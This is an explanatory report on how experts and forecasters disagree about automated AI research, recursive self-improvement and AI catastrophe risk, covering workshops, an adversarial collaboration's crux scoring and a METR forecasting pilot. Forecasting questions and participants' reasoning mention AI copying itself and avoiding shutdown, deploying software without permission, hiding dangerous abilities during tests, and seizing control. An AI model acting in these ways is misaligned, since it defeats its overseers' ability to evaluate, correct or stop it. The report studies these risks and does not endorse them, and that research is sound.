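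Keeping the same opinion in such a case can be reasonable. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of appearing if an intelligence explosion is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds of an explosion by 80/60, or about 1.33. Someone who started at 5% should move to 6.6%, and someone who started at 90% should move to 92.3%. The sceptic would need about ten independent findings of this kind to reach 50%. If a finding is equally likely either way, neither person should change their estimate.

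Explaining away an awkward result can be good science too. In the 1840s, astronomers saw that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some of them blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. Astronomers later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet, and in 1915 Einstein's theory accounted for the orbit without one. Blaming an unknown planet was reasonable both times because astronomers knew where to look for it.

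The excuses about AI can pass the same test. Someone who blames the software for AI's poor computer use should predict how much better the models will do once they have better software, and how soon. Someone who thinks AI is only taking the easy tasks should describe a hard one in advance and predict that AI will still fail at it in two years. A view becomes untestable when its holder won't name any such result, or never loses confidence and names a new obstacle each time AI overcomes the last one.

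The two camps' predictions can be tested, but perhaps too late to be useful. The sceptics will have been wrong if AI research speeds up for years without people, and those who expected an explosion will have been wrong if AI does all the research and progress still slows down. Neither result would be much help to a government that has to decide on precautions beforehand, which is why Toner and colleagues describe automated AI research as a possible source of major strategic surprise.

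### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies if AI did take over AI research. Some found it obvious that such a system would soon be good at almost everything, because it could train other models for any task, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought it would still struggle to design biological molecules or predict how foreign governments would react, because someone has to collect the data or see what happens.

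Part of the disagreement is about sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. AI that can learn a trade from a few dozen examples can spread quickly into fields where records are scarce, but if it needs a hundred thousand, companies will first have to gather them, one field at a time. Toner and colleagues give the example of OpenAI engineers who worked directly with farmers in Iowa during a project with John Deere. AI companies produce data on AI research themselves every day, so they could automate their own work completely and still lack the data to make AI useful in other fields.

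Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* supports the more cautious side. It argues that AI researchers solve problems in the fields they focus on, seldom by accident, and that progress only sometimes generalises to other fields, in ways that are hard to track. But this describes AI development led by people, and AI that did the research itself could focus on many more fields at once.

The disagreement is also about serial experimentation, in which the result of each experiment determines what to try next. Suppose developing a new material takes 20 such rounds of experiments, each lasting three weeks. The work takes 60 weeks however fast AI works between rounds and however many laboratories run in parallel. Better judgement could still reduce the number of rounds. If AI needed only ten, the work would take 30 weeks.

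Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment at the company Noetik and spoke in the same podcast episode as Toner, gave drug toxicity as a real example. A drug may turn out to be toxic within seconds or only after months or years, the effect can depend on the dose and the species, and the only real way to find out is to give the drug to a living animal. Mahajan added that tens of thousands of PhD students already produce very good ideas, most of which are too expensive to test. This is a serious objection to the expectation that automated research will transform medicine within months. It applies much less in fields where simulation works well, as it does for many robotics tasks, or where automated laboratories can run experiments without people.

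If AI needs a lot of data or slow trial and error in fields other than AI research, large effects in those fields will lag behind automation inside the AI companies, and governments could use that time to respond. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues may have expected such a delay when they forecast modest growth even in the rapid scenario. This dispute could be settled before full automation, unlike the one over an explosion. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether sample efficiency improves as companies automate more of their research, how well training in simulation transfers to the real world, and whether automated data collection succeeds.

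### What to watch

The participants agreed that collecting more evidence would be worthwhile even if people interpreted it differently. They drew up and ranked a long list of indicators. Toner and colleagues published 14 of them, marking those that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed especially easy to collect.

| | Marked as easy to collect | Not marked as easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
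| Marked as especially valuable | Ability to do long tasks; measured pace of AI research; impressions of AI researchers | Ability to do messy tasks; ability to learn on the job; size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate to AI |
| Not marked as especially valuable | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for running experiments; gap between internal and public models | Benchmarks for research ideas; benchmarks for strategy and leadership; research spending; employment patterns; the mix of tasks in AI research |

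A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of background knowledge, involves other people or has no clear measure of success. Test designers tend to avoid such tasks because they are hard to grade. A company can measure the pace of research by tracking the fall in computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

Some of the unmarked indicators are more revealing than they look. If a company gives more computing power to AI-designed experiments than to human-designed ones, its managers evidently trust AI's research taste. If it lays off junior engineers while hiring scientists, it probably expects to automate engineering soon but not science. However, hiring may change too slowly to give any warning if AI takes over the work quickly.

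The four kinds of benchmark cover successive levels of research, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. AI can fully automate research only once it reaches the highest level, and there may be little evidence about that level until shortly before that happens. The authors suggest timing how long AI takes to move from each level to the next. But this predicts the last step only if the steps are similar, and people who think Amdahl's law applies here expect the last one to be much harder. In January 2026, the authors knew of no benchmarks for the upper two levels.

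The marked indicators are not the best ones for distinguishing between trajectories, which is what the organisers had wanted. Most of them show how far automation has gone. A change in the mix of research tasks would be the most direct evidence for or against an expanding pie, because in that model people keep finding new work. Benchmarks for ideas and strategy would show whether the part of the work that limits the gain under Amdahl's law is shrinking. None of these indicators has either mark, while researchers' impressions have both. The authors mention METR's 2025 trial with software developers as a reason for caution about such impressions, but think they are still useful for learning which parts of the work need people.

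Companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to publish. Participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share. Outsiders still had little information more than a year after the workshop. In October 2026, the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called a report on how companies are pursuing self-improving AI a "rare look" at the subject.

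### An October 2026 event on self-improvement

That same month, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held an event at which recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic. Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist who attended, describes the event in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Its participants were more alike in outlook than CSET's, and they generally saw self-improvement as a bad prospect and an urgent one.

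Conitzer's working group had to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others, all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet with conditions over two sessions. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity. Others were as broad as deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

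The group soon found that it had to clarify how much of the work people could still do in recursive self-improvement. If AI does everything except obtain hardware and approve its own proposals, people may approve steps they no longer understand because the AI tells them the steps are safe.

Conitzer thinks the bigger problem was that members imagined different outcomes. One was a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. Another was AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. The most extreme was AI that understands the world in a way people can't grasp, so asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would do a lot to contain the first kind of AI but probably very little to contain the last.

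CSET's participants had argued mainly about whether AI progress would run away. The FAR.AI group shared an attitude to the risk, but even when they supposed that progress would run away, they could disagree about what they were preparing for. Part of their disagreement, as at CSET, was about whether AI's skills would carry over to the physical world. But this is one person's account of one group, and Conitzer inferred the three outcomes from the discussion. Asking each member to write down the outcome they had in mind before proposing any conditions would have been a better test.

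Workshop participants also disagreed about whether AI developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tested this with a simple game. A player who goes ahead gains 1, but each project does the same expected harm to both players. If the harm is 0.75, a player who goes ahead alone has a net gain of 0.25, but if both go ahead they each lose 0.5, so it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the harm is only 0.25, both have a net gain of 0.5 when both go ahead, and there is no dilemma. If the harm is 1.5, going ahead is a mistake even for a selfish player.

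The result changes again if two projects are no more dangerous than one, for example because self-improving AI would either always end humanity or never do so. With a harm of 1.5, a player who expects the other to go ahead loses 0.5 by also going ahead and 1.5 by holding back. Both may then go ahead, although each would hold back if they trusted the other to do the same. Attendees who argued about the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have disagreed mostly about how dangerous self-improving AI is and whether a second project adds to the danger.

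## The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to work out why they disagreed about the danger from AI, compared with the day and a half that people with opposing views had at CSET's workshop. Half of the 22 thought AI might well wipe out humanity this century, and the other half thought this very unlikely. The institute had tried once before to get similar groups to persuade each other.

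### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar puts the number of forecasters at 169, a mix of superforecasters and experts on existential risk. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

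AI won its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected. The two groups' failure to persuade each other is more interesting than these errors, because they often agreed about near-term AI progress.

Critics thought the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and could not absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that the discussion died down and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. The institute designed its 2023 study partly to test these complaints.

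### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. These sceptics had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved them.

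The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the human population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them later questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching reading list for the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

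Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They also debated on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when the tone became combative. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

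Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of the concerned group's change was a response to the news. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI risk (GPT-4 had just come out). Despite the gap between the medians, the closest members of the two groups nearly agreed by the end, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

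One sceptic raised their forecast for an unusual reason. They saw a 50% chance that they would change it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it must already be too low. They raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again to one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together, whereas the 2023 participants were mostly limited to exchanging arguments about events decades away.

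### How the study scored a crux

A question may have an answer that would change someone's mind but is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would matter on average, so they weighted each possible change of mind by the probability of the answer that would cause it.

Call the possible crux C and the catastrophe U. Each participant gave three probabilities: that U happens, that C happens, and that U happens if C does. Those three imply a fourth:

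P(U if not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

The value of information is how far the answer should move one person's forecast:

value of information = P(C) × D(yes) + (1 − P(C)) × D(no)

D measures the distance from the old forecast, p, to the new one, q. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 10:

D = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, Alice's forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%, which implies a fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The Kullback–Leibler divergences of these two forecasts from the original 20% are 0.00797 and 0.00267 (using base-10 logarithms). Weighted by the probability of each answer, they average about 0.0045, which is the question's value to Alice. Knowing for certain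 whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the most that Alice could learn.

Using logarithms gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, and the team thought this often mattered more than a move from 15% to 18%.

The value of discrimination is how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. The team measured the gap by adding the distance from Alice's forecast to Bob's and the distance back. If their forecasts are a and b, the sum simplifies to:

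gap = (a − b) × (log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b)))

value of discrimination = gap now − (P × gap if yes + (1 − P) × gap if no)

P is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. To calculate it, the team multiplied their odds, took the square root and turned the result back into a probability. A positive value means the answer should bring the two people closer, and a negative value means it should push them apart.

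### One crux in numbers

The question that did most to narrow the gap was about METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom the percentage narrowing was at the median. Blake, a sceptic, thought a positive finding 15% likely, and Yael, from the concerned group, thought it 31.5% likely. (Both names are aliases.)

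| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Difference in points | Gap by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The compromise probability of a positive finding is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.467, roughly 5% smaller than the present gap.

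Rosenberg and colleagues express this as 1.22 percentage points, or 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the ordinary differences in the table gives a slightly smaller narrowing, about one point. In either case, resolving the study's best crux would leave almost all of the disagreement in place.

Even that small narrowing depends on the compromise probability. Yael cannot, without inconsistency, expect to become less worried on average, for the same reason that the sceptic raised their own forecast. The gap between them should on average stay at 22.7 points if Yael is right that a positive finding is 31.5% likely, and shrink to about 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. The expected narrowing therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that METR will probably find nothing, in which case Yael would worry less, while Blake would barely move either way.

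### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, beginning with poor engagement. In a final survey, they asked participants for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction would take many steps, that killing everybody is hard and that thought experiments are weak evidence. The concerned group listed much the same arguments for the sceptical side. The sceptics correctly identified the concerned group's arguments about fast progress, careless developers and the difficulty of alignment.

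The sceptics' list omitted the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed this important omission.

The team calls this moderate evidence against poor engagement in its summary, but strong evidence in its conclusion. Moderate seems right, because the organisers judged for themselves how well the lists matched and did not ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them. Still, 80 hours of reading and argument is far more than most people spend on the subject, so Alexander's explanation now looks much less likely.

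### What the answers by 2030 would change

The two groups sometimes expected different things to happen in the next few years. The median concerned participant thought the US government was 80% likely to require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the median sceptic said 10%. But both thought this rule would make no difference to the chance of catastrophe. The same was true of five other questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

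The table gives the value of information for the median member of each group, as a share of the most that person could learn.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
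| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

People in both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. This can be reasonable, because if someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too.

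But the answer to a question like this can widen the disagreement between the groups. If the five alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried. If they don't, the concerned group will worry more and the sceptics' views will stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that, for the median pair, the answer should widen the gap by about 10%.

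A good shared crux is an event whose probability people dispute but whose implications they agree on. METR's tests only partly fit this definition, because most of the disagreement would remain even if METR found all three abilities. The median sceptic would still put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or less, and the median concerned participant would put it at 25% or more.

Low forecasts also limit how much any single question can be expected to change them. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The team asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how far participants would change their forecasts if several surprising events happened together.

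The study asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a group of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes in 2026 appears to meet the condition, although the question left the decision to a panel. By the participants' forecasts, this should leave the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%, almost where they ended the study. It would be worth asking the participants whether their estimates match those forecasts.

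### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups largely agreed that very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

At a participant's suggestion, the team asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10 in the median country, where it had recently been 5.7.

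| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the two groups gave fairly similar chances of a bad outcome, 40% and 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that different long-term expectations explain part of the dispute, because the sceptics think AI needs much more time to become dangerous. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

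I would not make much of the 40% and 30%.

The groups probably had different outcomes in mind. For outcomes before 2100, the sceptics' separate medians add up to 6.5% for low life satisfaction and less than 0.1% for extinction. The concerned group's medians add up to 3% for low life satisfaction and 15.5% for extinction. Medians don't strictly add, but the contrast is large. The published figures for later centuries combine all outcomes, so they don't show whether the sceptics expect extinction then or just an unhappier world.

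The two groups still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. When the team asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median answer was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

### Where the burden of proof lies

The fourth explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which would affect their judgement on much more than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, when the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction.

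A participant with the alias Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose two people agree that each of five independent steps has a 75% chance of going well, and disagree only about whether one failure is enough to cause extinction. The person who thinks extinction requires all five steps to go badly gets a probability of 0.25 to the power of five, or about 0.1%. The person who thinks survival requires all five to go well gets a 0.75 to the power of five, or about 24%, chance of survival and a 76% chance of extinction.

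Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if it shows up on other subjects. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another reader thought the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

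That explains well why the concerned group argues as it does, but it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. A third comment made this point and added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that failing to move skilled forecasters is a bad sign. However, the forecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

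The study cannot separate worldview from profession. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who tend to start a forecast from how often similar events have happened, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety. A stronger test would include worried superforecasters and sceptical safety researchers, with questions for all participants about an unrelated dispute.

### Small groups and unstable answers

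Each group had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much this mattered by drawing many simulated groups from the participants and ranking the questions again for each. A few of the concerned group's top cruxes kept their ranks, but most of the rankings, especially the sceptics', could be due to chance. The institute has published the forecasts and code as *adversarial-collab*.

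The organisers chose participants for their opposing views, and the funder's staff helped to choose one side. This is reasonable in a study of why people disagree, since a random sample might have contained few people at either end. But it means the 20% and 0.12% figures reflect the views of two selected groups, not those of AI experts or forecasters in general.

The conditional forecasts are a bigger weakness. One question described two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below the forecast they started with. Individual answers to the one-hour version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some forecasters may have imagined that AI was running out of control, and others that the disasters had frightened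 governments into acting.

The same problem affects the METR question. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only barely show the three abilities. Ume, from the concerned group, would have dropped from 60% to 3% after a positive finding, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that participants may have pictured different events, and think better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

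Participants may also misjudge what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected particular policies to make little difference, but three of its members became less worried when politicians started paying attention.

### What it says about self-improvement

Two of the ten-minute questions were about something close to recursive self-improvement. One asked whether, by 2030, an AI would write software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it, without being asked to write it or permitted to deploy it. The other asked whether the computing power needed to match the best score on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself.

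| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 10% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 30% | 0.21% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 20.7% | 0.10% |
| Hundredfold efficiency gain within a month | 15% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 32% | 0.30% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 23.1% | 0.10% |

Both groups saw these events as bad signs, and the efficiency question was one of the better ones for narrowing the gap between them. But even after a hundredfold efficiency gain in a month, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at only 0.3%. This suggests that much of the sceptics' doubt is about what would follow self-improvement: whether AI would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone and whether society would stop it.

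The questions are a poor fit for the self-improvement seen in 2026. Anthropic's staff ask Claude to write code, so that work would not count as unasked. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold gain in a single month would be about two years' progress, far beyond the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. A self-improvement loop could build up steadily until 2030 without the answer to either question becoming "yes". The concerned group's forecasts imply that its members should then worry slightly less, even though the process they fear would be under way.

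The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but not to displace humans as the main force in the world for another 350 years. They mentioned a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and delays in adoption, much like the bottlenecks that CSET's participants discussed. Some of the concerned group, by contrast, thought that human-level AI would soon speed up AI research and leave people far behind.

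Rosenberg and colleagues list the sceptics' 350-year gap as an open question. Sceptics might doubt that automating research would speed it up much, or they might expect AI capabilities to grow explosively but take centuries to turn into power over the physical world. Nobody asked the participants how fast AI would improve once it was doing the research.

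## Conditional forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study on how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. The 18 participants, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

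Conditional forecasts like these can show what two people disagree about. If their forecasts converge when both assume that AI can do a certain kind of research, they mainly disagree about whether AI will be able to do it. If the forecasts still differ, they disagree about what would happen next.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines gains in computing power and algorithms into one number. Its growth from an old model to a new one is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the new model using only the old model's algorithms. This assumes they had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the new model uses twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

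According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra forecast AGI in a 2020 report by estimating the computing power needed to train something like a human brain. Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into extra computing power and reached a median date of 2050. Later models added a feedback loop. Their designers estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of research tasks from AI that can do all of them.

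Participants in the pilot estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have grown a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year, while continuing at the old pace would give a hundredfold gain. Someone who took "threefold" to mean that the yearly growth factor triples, from 10 to 30, would expect a 900-fold gain in two years, about a thousandth of what the question requires.

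The requirement is harder to meet if growth in the supply of chips can't speed up. Suppose the tenfold growth came from four times as much computing power and algorithms that were 2.5 times as efficient. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, algorithms would have to become 250 times as efficient each year, which is about six times their old pace rather than three. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They saw the most potential for rapid gains in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first large stage of training.

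Six years of progress in two would put AI four years ahead of trend, which is too small a lead to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

### The superforecasters moved and the experts didn't

| Assumption about AI's research ability | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

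The assumption about month-long projects shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and the superforecasters did nearly all the moving.

A condition can raise a forecast a lot only if the forecaster did not already expect the condition to be met. A superforecaster whose forecast would rise from 8% to 18% cannot consistently have thought the condition more than 44% likely, because 44% of 18% is about 8%. The experts' figures imply almost no such limit, so the experts might have been nearly sure that AI would manage month-long projects by 2027, or might have thought that this would make little difference.

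The participants' written reasons suggest that their prior expectations affected their forecasts. One called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another thought that novelty and open-ended planning were important for speeding up AI research, and that the month-long projects were harder than existing tests. Success on such a project would surprise only someone who doubts that AI can plan and innovate. METR does not say which groups these participants belonged to, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

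The experts gave higher odds of a threefold acceleration, and thought it more likely than not, if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently saw a big difference between beating researchers on a month-long project and replacing them. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical even under that condition, so they seem to have doubted that full replacement would speed up progress that much. The two groups' forecasts were therefore close for month-long projects, but they disagreed about the effect of full replacement.

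METR concludes that observing whether AI can compete with people on these projects resolves most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 25% chance. For their forecasts to be consistent, the superforecasters' probability of acceleration would have to drop to about 4.7% if AI failed, while the experts' would stay near 19.8%, widening the gap to about 15 points. This arithmetic does not hold exactly for medians, but it shows why the earlier adversarial collaboration scored possible cruxes on both possible answers.

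A conditional forecast also does not isolate a cause. If AI beat researchers on month-long projects by 2027, progress would probably have been fast already, perhaps because of heavy investment. Some of the rise from 8% to 18% may reflect that existing pace rather than a belief that automated research speeds up progress.

### Why RE-Bench made little difference

In METR's RE-Bench test, AI agents and human experts attempt the same machine-learning research tasks, each about a day's work. When the test came out, an AI agent had already beaten every human expert at one of the tasks, writing faster code for a graphics chip.

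The pilot's participants considered a score of 1.4, which one of them described as roughly the average of the best human scores. Neither group changed its forecast much, because many participants already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. For example, if someone thought the score 90% likely and acceleration 8% likely, seeing AI reach the score would raise their forecast of acceleration only to 8.9%, even if acceleration were impossible without it.

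Other participants doubted that the score would mean much. One saw at least a 50% chance of AI reaching it but pointed out that the tasks are few and never change, so developers may unintentionally train for the test, in which case a high score would not show that AI could do other research. Another cited Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, whose interviewees had suggested harder, open-ended tests. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) also treated success on RE-Bench as a starting point, and added an estimate of how much longer it would take before AI could handle real work at a leading company.

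Models now do very well on tests of this length. The forum user wunan noted in *wunan's shortform* that Anthropic has described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the top to tell models apart. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems across the sciences. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Both needed less than two hours on average. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods, which fits the participant's worry about novelty.

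AI does less well when it has to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 tasks in AI research and development, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. The best model closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score, and none averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

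Neither result settles whether AI meets the pilot's condition, which is about beating human researchers. A perfect score may be beyond people too, and most researchers do not produce a publishable new training method in a month. There is also evidence that AI is getting close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at a 40-hour time horizon. A working month is about 160 hours, or two more doublings. (METR's own figure for Mythos was 3.1 hours, but on software tasks and at 80% reliability.)

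Better judgement in choosing experiments could also loosen the limit that both groups saw in computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. Since GPT-5.2, the research progress that models get from a given amount of experimental computing has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on Epoch AI's index of general capability. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply that progress by about 4.5 (95% confidence interval: 2.2 to 9.4). *TasteVal* calls its extrapolations naive because they assume that the rate would be the same inside the leading companies.

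### What would happen to society

The pilot's participants disagreed far more about the consequences of rapid progress. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. A doubling would indicate extremely rapid growth, and a halving would indicate instability. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%.

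Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap between them. If the assumption doubled each forecast, for example, an expert would go from 20% to 40% and a superforecaster from 0.4% to 0.8%, which would widen the gap in percentage points. They would agree on how much acceleration multiplies the risk but still disagree about the size of the initial risk.

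The experts' concern probably didn't depend on acceleration alone. For example, an expert might give acceleration a 20% chance and an extreme event an 18% chance, rising to 50% if progress accelerates. Acceleration would then account for 10 of the 18 percentage points. The other eight imply a 10% chance of the event if progress doesn't accelerate, which is still more than 20 times the superforecasters' median.

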